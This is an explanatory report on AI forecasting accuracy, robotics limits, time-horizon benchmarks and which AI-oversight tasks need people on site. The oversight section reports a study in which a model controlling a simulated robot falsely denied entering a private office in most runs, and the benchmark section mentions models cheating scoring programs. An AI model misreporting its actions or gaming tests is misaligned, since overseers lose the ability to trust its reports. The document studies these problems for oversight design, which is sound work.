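In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, though formal validation could take several years. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports this result and adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The full 2016 definition, which also requires AI to choose the theorems, is harder to judge, but few people would now defend a date of 2059. Planned Obsolescence had a similar difficulty with its January prediction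 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. It decided in the summer that the prediction was wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than it had looked (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

Researchers were making the same mistake quite recently. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of AI Impacts' survey. According to Todd, the respondents' median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

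The 2016 respondents also expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 31 to 46 years, depending on where the respondents had studied, but AI researchers like themselves only in 80 to 124 years. Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox implies the opposite order, and events so far fit that order better. This matters for oversight because AI researchers design most of the safety tests. If people had reserved that work for themselves in 2016 because they expected AI to be unable to do it this century, they would already need to reconsider.

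Comparing the laundry and theorem forecasts is a little unfair, though, because by 2026 a forecast of 2022 could have proved too early or too late, while a forecast of 2059 could only have proved too late. A fairer test compares forecasts that were due at about the same time. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write simple sorting programs by 2024 and good high-school history essays by early 2026, and it did both ahead of schedule. They also expected a robot to be able to assemble any LEGO set by late 2024, but Epoch AI's finding about unfamiliar objects makes it doubtful that any robot can do so yet. These few milestones still suggest that researchers expected physical work too early and computer work too late.

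### A panel that keeps score

Most people in these surveys spent about 15 minutes on their answers, and nobody knows which of them forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 partly to find out which experts do. It surveys the same people every month and asks many questions that it can score within a year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The institute also polls 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

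In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

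The definition leaves out physical work. A system could meet it without being able to fold a shirt or walk round a data centre, so the 2050 date doesn't indicate how long site inspections will need people. The definition is also easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, which covered every task and required machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the LEAP experts gave a later date for it than the researchers in the 2023 survey gave for the harder one. They were different people answering at different times, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on either date.

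For an earlier LEAP question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. The blogger titotal, following up doubts that Yarrow Bouchard had raised, pointed out that the experts had been asked to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, not how likely the scenario was.

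An example adapted from titotal shows why this matters. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The forecaster should therefore answer about 36% (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). A forecaster with the same expectations of the panel who answers 23% must believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. Probably few panellists did this calculation, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can tell what the 23% means.

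The organisers corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". They defended asking experts to predict a future vote because they can score those predictions, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. They also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. Both points are fair, and titotal accepted them but suggested also asking directly for the probability.

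Bouchard also objected to how the scenarios treat robots. Even in the "slow" scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect a reliable household robot in mid-2032. No scenario matched the view of a panellist who expected language models to advance quickly and robots to stay clumsy.

### The range of views in late 2026

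Three forecasts from November 2026 are much more aggressive than the panel's. They come from the AI Futures Project (which published the scenario *AI 2027*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Erdil, whose forecast is the most cautious of the three.

| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert | Outperform most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
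| Erdil | Automate all work | 2040 (median) |
| Patel | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's main evidence is its estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that is right, better models arrive sooner and speed up the research further. The group has revised its dates in both directions. A new forecasting model published around the end of 2025 gave later dates than its old one, but *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought one author's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best researchers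 would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down.

Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. He had once given AGI a 60% chance by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast, and earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that other fields would follow. But programs can check mathematics easily, so the forecast for every field by 2030 depends on AI's mathematical skill carrying over to tasks that require judgement.

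Erdil doubts that intelligence alone will transform the economy. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as extra horsepower. Epoch AI identifies a related disagreement between Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Erdil thinks benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close full automation is, so he gives new records less weight than Lifland does. Even so, a median of 2040 is much sooner than the 30 years in the podcast's title, though the two forecasts may not describe quite the same thing.

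These forecasters could all be right about different things. AI might replace the best AI researchers in 2027, while shops, hospitals and building sites take until 2040 to change. In that case, the AI Futures date matters most for someone planning oversight of AI companies, because designing safety tests and reviewing experiments are AI research tasks that companies could automate long before the rest of the economy changes.

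### How recent forecasts did

Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025, which the website AI Digest had collected in a survey. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
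| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They did well on most benchmarks, underestimated hacking and revenue, and expected much more public concern than there was. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", which it did. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner, so a good record over one year can't settle the argument between people like Lifland and Erdil.

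The LEAP experts, who expected slower progress, did worse. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so the gain in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest, but the experts had expected it to take five years.

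The same thing happened with time horizons. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so over 80% of the predicted rise had already happened.

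Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts finds that almost all of them underestimated progress. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most panellists expected. Models had already reached 94% by September. Superforecasters underestimated progress most. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it predicted.

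Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. First, progress sped up in 2024, and Todd forecast a pace between the old and new ones instead of assuming that the new one would last. Second, Todd misread low benchmark scores. At the low end of a benchmark, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a poor score may be only a few steps from a good one. Todd correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far, which fits Erdil's view that AI's abilities can improve without a matching change in the economy.

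### Robots, and rules that depend on a forecast

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at computer work. There is less evidence about forecasts for robots, and they have erred in both directions. Researchers were too optimistic about laundry, but some economists in the early 2000s were too pessimistic about driving in city traffic. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году* that Goldman Sachs recently tripled its forecast of humanoid robot production in 2030, but producing more robots does not mean they will be good at housework.

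Forecasters also disagree about how quickly working robots will spread. The median LEAP expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one professional forecaster calls humanoid robots experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy, while another expects them to affect labourers' jobs soon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that every technology that reshaped the world economy took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so. His argument is about whole economies, and a data-centre operator could buy inspection robots much sooner.

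A rule with a fixed end date can end human work too late or too early. Suppose that in December 2025 a regulator had required people to review difficult code until 2030, because experts expected models to solve only a third of hard problems by then. That reason would have stopped being true within weeks, and companies might have kept paying for human reviews that caught less than an AI review would. Now suppose that in 2016 a regulator had planned to end human site inspections in 2022, because it assumed that a robot able to fold laundry could also open cabinets and trace cables. By 2022 the inspectors would have moved to other jobs, and no robot could have replaced them.

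The second mistake is harder to undo, because training inspectors takes years and switching on a software reviewer takes minutes. Whatever the forecasts, a regulator should therefore see a robot do the whole inspection on an ordinary site before letting the inspectors go. For computer-based oversight, the regulator has to repeat the tests often. The 80% time horizon doubled while the LEAP panel was still answering, so even a yearly test could leave a rule badly out of date.

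## Physical work: what robots can do, and which oversight tasks need someone on site

Inspecting a data centre involves many small physical tasks, such as walking the aisles, opening cabinets, moving cables aside and reading labels. Robots already do some of these well and can barely attempt others. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) similarly breaks the US economy down into tasks and estimates how much of its physical work robots could do today.

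### An index of what robots can do

The study covers about 19,000 tasks in roughly 900 occupations. It counts as a robot any machine that senses its surroundings and acts on its own, which includes self-driving cars. A language model rated the tasks on a four-step scale:

- Robots cannot do it.
- Robots can do it in a place designed around them, such as an assembly line.
- Robots can do it in a reasonably orderly place, such as a warehouse.
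- Robots can do it in an unstructured place, such as a public road.

Physical tasks take up 46% of Americans' working time. Robots can do about three-quarters of that work, or 34% of all working time, but mostly in more controlled settings. The physical work they can do in unstructured places makes up only about 1% of all working time. Drivers and warehouse workers spend much of their day on tasks that robots can do, but today's robots can do little of the work of nurses and general repair workers, even in highly controlled conditions.

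Robots can compete with people on cost in just 0.3% of job tasks. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the index, explains the small share with the example of welding. A robot with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished joints. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97% of it.

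Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. Anthropic projects that if this continues, robots will take 40 years to become competitive on 10% of tasks. By this estimate, more physical work stays with people because robots are too expensive than because robots can't do it, at least where an employer could rearrange the workplace to suit a robot.

### How far to trust the index

A model produced the ratings from task descriptions, without any tests of robots on the tasks. A short description of an equipment inspection may omit whether the equipment stands on an open floor or behind a bolted panel, and a robot might be able to inspect it only on the open floor. The model also learned about robots from published material, and robotics companies have more reason to publish their successes than their failures.

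The ratings have some historical support. Over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs the index rates as more open to robots. However, many of those jobs were in factories, where foreign competition also hurt workers.

The 40-year projection is shakier because it depends on one price trend continuing for decades. A fall of 3% a year for 40 years would cut prices by about 70%. At 10% a year, the same cut would take less than 12 years. Some robots have become cheap much faster than that. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, reports that Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with basic models at about $1,600, though a basic model may not do the same work. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks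 from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030.

The cost of each job also depends on how fast the robot works. A robot that becomes twice as fast does each job for half as much, even if its price stays the same. A modest price cut alone would change little. According to 최, robots that were 20% cheaper would compete with people on only 0.8% of working time.

Another index starts from theory instead of from today's robots. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 tasks on four features that Moravec's paradox suggests, including how much people vary in performance and how much training data exists. Maintenance, agriculture and construction were the hardest to automate, while management and science were among the easiest. The two indexes measure different things, but both rate repair work as hard to automate. Their agreement makes the result a little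 more believable, though neither index can replace a trial with a real robot.

### What happens when robots try

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) collects the evidence from such trials. The success rates vary greatly with the task and the setting, and many come from the companies that built the robots.

| Task | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading and picking goods in warehouses | Over 99% | Set areas, with people dealing with exceptions |
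| Folding towels for commercial laundries | 99% | Over 200,000 similar items in three months |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Demonstrations by the developer |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About five times slower than a person |
| Folding jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower than a person |
| Assorted precision tasks, such as turning a key | About 52% | Often with hours of practice on the task |

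Even simple household jobs include parts that no robot had demonstrated by February 2026. Robots had dropped rubbish bags into an outdoor bin and carried them out of a building, but none had lifted a bag from an indoor bin and tied it shut. Robots had cooked meat and made a sandwich, but apart from specialised kitchen machines, none had made pasta or a salad.

Anthropic's index counts a task as one a robot can do even if the robot can do it only in a place designed for robots, and a home isn't such a place. This helps to reconcile the index's three-quarters figure with the 12% success rate on household tasks in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Household tasks also have many steps. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete ten in a row about 60% of the time. At 80% a step, that falls to about 11%.

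In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested whether several general-purpose language models could control a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models chose each movement themselves, they succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts. They did much better when they supervised a policy, a separate neural network already trained to turn instructions into movements. But a model supervising the policy generally did worse than the policy on its own.

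The same researchers had models steer a robot dog through eleven tests of navigation and spatial reasoning. A trained policy controlled the legs, while the model chose where to go using a forward-facing camera. The best model scored 54 out of 100. Newer models were better at detecting and correcting turns that fell short, but they still failed when they had to remember a layout or keep track of the robot's position. Those failures would matter in a data centre, because a report about the wrong cabinet is worse than no report, and the aisles look much alike.

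### Why physical work is hard

Many people judge robots by videos, which may show the only success in 100 attempts. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) suggests watching for what the robot avoids, and lists the abilities a general-purpose robot would need.

No robot hand yet combines human levels of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands bend in more ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but those sensors wear out under heavy use. The software that controls the hand may be just as hard to build. To tighten a bolt in a cramped space, a robot has to plan a sequence of joint positions, and floppy objects such as cables can shift suddenly while it works.

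Robots also have trouble making sense of a cluttered scene. They must pick out the right object, decide where to grip it and avoid knocking over anything beside it. Then they must plan a sequence of steps and revise it when a bolt sticks or a child runs in. Newman adds that a robot needs to know things nobody in the room will say, such as whether a care-home resident with a hitch in their step always walks that way or is about to fall.

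Training data for robots is scarce because nobody has kept a record of physical work comparable to the books and web pages that language models learned from. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from data collected in about 104 homes and could then tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it often failed on the first try. They regard coping with new places and objects as the main bottleneck, ahead of speed.

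Hardware also limits what robots can do. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours and can carry more, but they handle rough ground poorly.

These problems affect some physical jobs more than others. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room without doing harm, but not when it reaches for a glass. That is why robots already inspect pipelines and power lines but can't assemble a flat-pack dressing table. An inspection that consists of walking and filming is therefore feasible for robots, but they are much further from doing one that includes opening things and taking them apart.

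### How many robots could companies build?

Even if someone solved all of these problems tomorrow, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

The study's tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid in the study needs six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year. Either supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any.

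*Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year. At full capacity, that line would need about twice as many reducers as the world was making for all uses when Denain and Rivière did their study. Suppliers can expand, since reducers are far easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum.

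Factories also take time to build. A new one takes six to nine months in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can be quicker. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots could be made if they became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They thought manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even then most would have no robot competitor.

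A shortage of humanoid robots could protect the jobs of cleaners and builders for years without protecting those of people who inspect buildings. A regulator would need hundreds or thousands of robots, not millions, and they wouldn't have to look human. Manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, mainly to meet demand for inspection, security and surveillance.

### The case for faster change

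At a Beijing competition in August 2026, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, Asséo (2026) and co-author François Candelon use the race to argue that physical AI is arriving far faster than companies and governments expect. They acknowledge that the winner couldn't stop and crashed into the padding beyond the finish line. Robots' balance has improved much faster than their ability to deal with surprises. The two investors think robots will handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15, though Asséo has a financial interest in robotics.

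Progress in language models may help robotics more than progress in robot hardware. In August 2025, Anthropic asked teams of employees with no robotics expertise to get a robot dog to perform several tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Opus 4.7, without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at everything the teams had completed. Connecting a computer to a robot is largely a software problem, so this result is better evidence of how quickly AI can set up a robot than of how well the robot can use its body. But set-up is expensive, and making it cheaper would make robots worth using in places where they currently aren't.

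General-purpose models have also begun to improve at handling objects. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which OpenAI's Astra beat the best models built specially for controlling robots. If that result holds outside the laboratory, robotics could benefit directly from the money and effort companies put into language models. But Anthropic estimates that robots have historically become able to do only about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. At that pace, in 34 years they still couldn't do half of the work they can't do now. The historical rate mostly comes from a period when engineers programmed each robot for a narrow job, so it's a poor guide if one model can now learn many jobs.

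### Which oversight tasks need someone on site

Researchers who study how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI have worked out some of the physical jobs. In the 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Akash Wasil and colleagues divide verification methods into three groups. The first works from a distance, such as satellite images and energy monitoring. The second needs access, such as inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The third relies on features of the chips themselves. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which an inspector could later retrieve. The scheme also requires tracking chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly stockpile them.

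A data centre operator or national regulator would need people for many of the same jobs even without a treaty. No robot can do some of these jobs, and where a robot could, someone would have to check what it reported.

#### Inspecting the building

Robots can already do much of a walk-through inspection. They inspect infrastructure in remote places very reliably, and drones film the insides of boilers and mine shafts where people can't safely go. A mapped data centre with flat floors is easier to inspect than these places.

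It is harder to know whether a robot's account of its work is true. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the researchers described the situations in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. In 62 of 100 runs, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so 62% isn't an estimate of how often a working robot would give a false account. The result still shows that a robot's written report isn't enough evidence of where it went.

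Raw video is better evidence than a written summary, but an operator with something to hide could film a different hall or play back an old recording. The inspecting body could bring its own robot, choose the route on the day and place a fresh code on a cabinet for the camera to find. The body would need someone to guard the robot between visits and make sure nobody had altered it. The operator may also object to a roving camera that could record trade secrets.

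A flaw in a robot's software will appear at every site where the same model works. Human inspectors also miss things, and some take bribes, but different inspectors tend to make different mistakes. People should therefore inspect a random selection of sites in person, even where robots do most of the inspections. These visits check the robots' reports, so they will still be needed even if robots get better legs and cameras.

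#### Confirming what hardware is installed

An inspector can test whether the chips match the records by examining a random sample. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 100 to another site. If the inspector checks 300 of the declared positions at random, there is about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is empty or holds the wrong chip. The inspector must choose the positions, because the operator would avoid the 100 affected positions.

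At present, oversight tasks that involve opening a machine need a person on site. Rivière and Denain looked for a robot that could connect the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer and found none that had attempted the whole job. One system plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, but it took 27 seconds for each, and the ports were easy to reach. The battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids fit flexible connectors with 99% reliability at human speed, so robots may first match people at this work in factories, where every unit is the same.

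If chips could identify themselves electronically, inspectors would have to open fewer cabinets. Someone would still have to check that the chip sending the answer is the one in the cabinet, and that nobody has tampered with it. Random checks of declared positions also can't reveal chips the operator never declared, so inspectors would have to look for unlisted rooms and compare the site's power use with that of its declared equipment. People are needed for this work today because robots aren't capable enough, and they will be needed later because a robot's findings would need some independent checks.

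#### Keeping custody of keys

Some safeguards require somebody to physically hold an object, such as the key to a server room or a small device that authorises a restart after a shutdown. Physical Intelligence's robot has turned keys in a lockbox and a door, though about five times more slowly than a person and probably only in locks it had trained on. A robot's skill with keys hardly matters for these safeguards, because a good safe can hold a key more securely than a robot or a person can.

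The key holder's job is to refuse requests that shouldn't go ahead. If the AI system under supervision can send instructions to the robot that keeps the key, the key provides no protection, however dexterous the robot is. An operator could give separate keys to two people from different organisations and require both for a restart. A robot could watch the safe between uses, but someone would still have to inspect the seal and the log before relying on its report that nobody had opened the safe.

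#### Cutting the power

An operator can open a circuit breaker remotely in seconds, so cutting power doesn't usually require a robot or a person on site. But if the remote controls have failed or an intruder has taken them over, a screen may show that the machines are off while they are still running. A person on site can throw a manual switch and see whether the lights and fans stop.

A robot could also learn to throw the switch. But if it receives commands over the same network as the remote controls, one failure could disable both. A very simple machine on a separate circuit would avoid that, and might react faster than a guard at the other end of the building. People are therefore needed mainly as an independent backup, and to confirm that the shutdown worked.

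The person also has to know the building. Data centres have batteries and generators that keep the machines running when the grid fails, so disconnecting the main supply may not stop them. The only way to find out whether staff can shut down a site is to hold a drill, ideally at night, when the fewest people are there. Even a complete shutdown of one site won't stop copies of the model running elsewhere.

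#### Interviewing staff in person

An AI system doesn't need a robot body to interview a company's staff, because it can already ask questions through a laptop. But a person on site can choose whom to speak to without warning, notice who is missing that day and find a room away from the company's devices. An engineer worried about losing their job may also want to know exactly who will hear their answers, and that would be hard to promise if the interviewer were an AI running on the employer's computers or a model the employer had built. Someone would also need to check an AI's summary against the recording before accusing a company of anything.

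Interviewers learn more from people who know them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators from several organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. Evaluators who work there for months could hear about a skipped test over lunch, but a visiting inspector or a robot probably wouldn't.

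## Tests of computer-based work and research judgement

Much of the work of supervising AI happens at a computer, where people read code, design tests, choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. Researchers have measured AI's ability at this work more carefully than its ability at physical tasks such as opening a cabinet, and the results vary widely. In one recent study a model ran experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts, while in another the newest models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

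### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was hard to tell what a rising benchmark score meant for real work. Its researchers hire skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which stops one very slow attempt from dominating the average. Each AI model attempts every task six times, and staff review suspicious runs to see whether the model cheated the scoring program.

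For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

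A model can consistently solve some tasks near its time horizon and consistently fail others, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Much of its failure was therefore predictable to anyone who knew which tasks belonged to which third.

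METR's tasks are self-contained, so the people it times have about as much context as a new employee or a freelance contractor. Somebody who has worked on a project for years may do the same job much faster. A batch of short tasks is classed by the length of each task, so reading 1,000 agent transcripts at ten minutes each counts as a ten-minute task, even though it would keep a person busy for a month. For that kind of checking, the error rate on each transcript matters more than how long a task the model can complete.

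### How far to trust the figures

METR has relatively few long tasks and often has to estimate how long they would take a person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January. A person would need at least eight hours for 31 of them, but METR had timed people on only five of those.

The uncertainty grows as models improve, because a model that succeeds at nearly every task provides little evidence of where its limit lies. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

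The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR adopted the January task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, although the model had not changed.

METR's average human times leave out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking those failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the time it takes horizons to double never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look too short lowers every model's horizon by the same proportion and does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the growth rate.

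Equal proportional gains in time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

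### The update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on how well public models do the work of AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

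METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months when it published its original chart, though some news reports attribute a figure of about four months to that chart as well. The estimate depends on which years and tasks METR includes.

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days |
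| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | Extended | About 110 days |

Growth has clearly been faster since 2024 than over the whole period. The November figure is no faster than METR's estimates for the years since 2024, so it is better evidence that the recent pace has continued than that growth is still accelerating. Under the original trend, the horizon doubles every seven months and grows about 3.3 times in a year, while a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best model would have a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that was much too low.

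A company would still be wrong to give its AI reviewer every investigation that a person could finish within a week, because the horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time.

### What a 50% horizon means at 99%

Suppose a model is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

where h is its 50% horizon. If h is ten hours, the model completes half of its ten-hour tasks and a quarter of its 20-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8 and solve for t:

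t = 10 × log(0.8) / log(0.5) = 3.2 hours

By the same calculation, a model that succeeds half the time on jobs that take a person more than a day's work would succeed 99% of the time only on jobs that take a person 8.7 minutes or less.

Real models' 80% horizons have been shorter, relative to their 50% horizons, than this formula predicts. Margondai and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model of this kind and put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, whereas the formula gives just under a third. The gap was wider for GPT-5. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's estimates of two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5 compared with the formula's 3.1.

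The table applies both ratios to a model with a ten-hour horizon. The right-hand column extends a curve of the same shape as METR's to higher success rates.

| Success rate needed | If failure is equally likely at every moment | If success falls off as it did for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 2 minutes |

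The formula overestimates success partly because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours show that their difficulty varied. A model will fail even a short task if the task requires something the model can't do.

The estimates in the 99% row are too unreliable to take literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program that rejects correct answers, even a perfect model scores 99%. Both estimates in the row also fall between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that a task's length hardly affects how difficult it is for AI.

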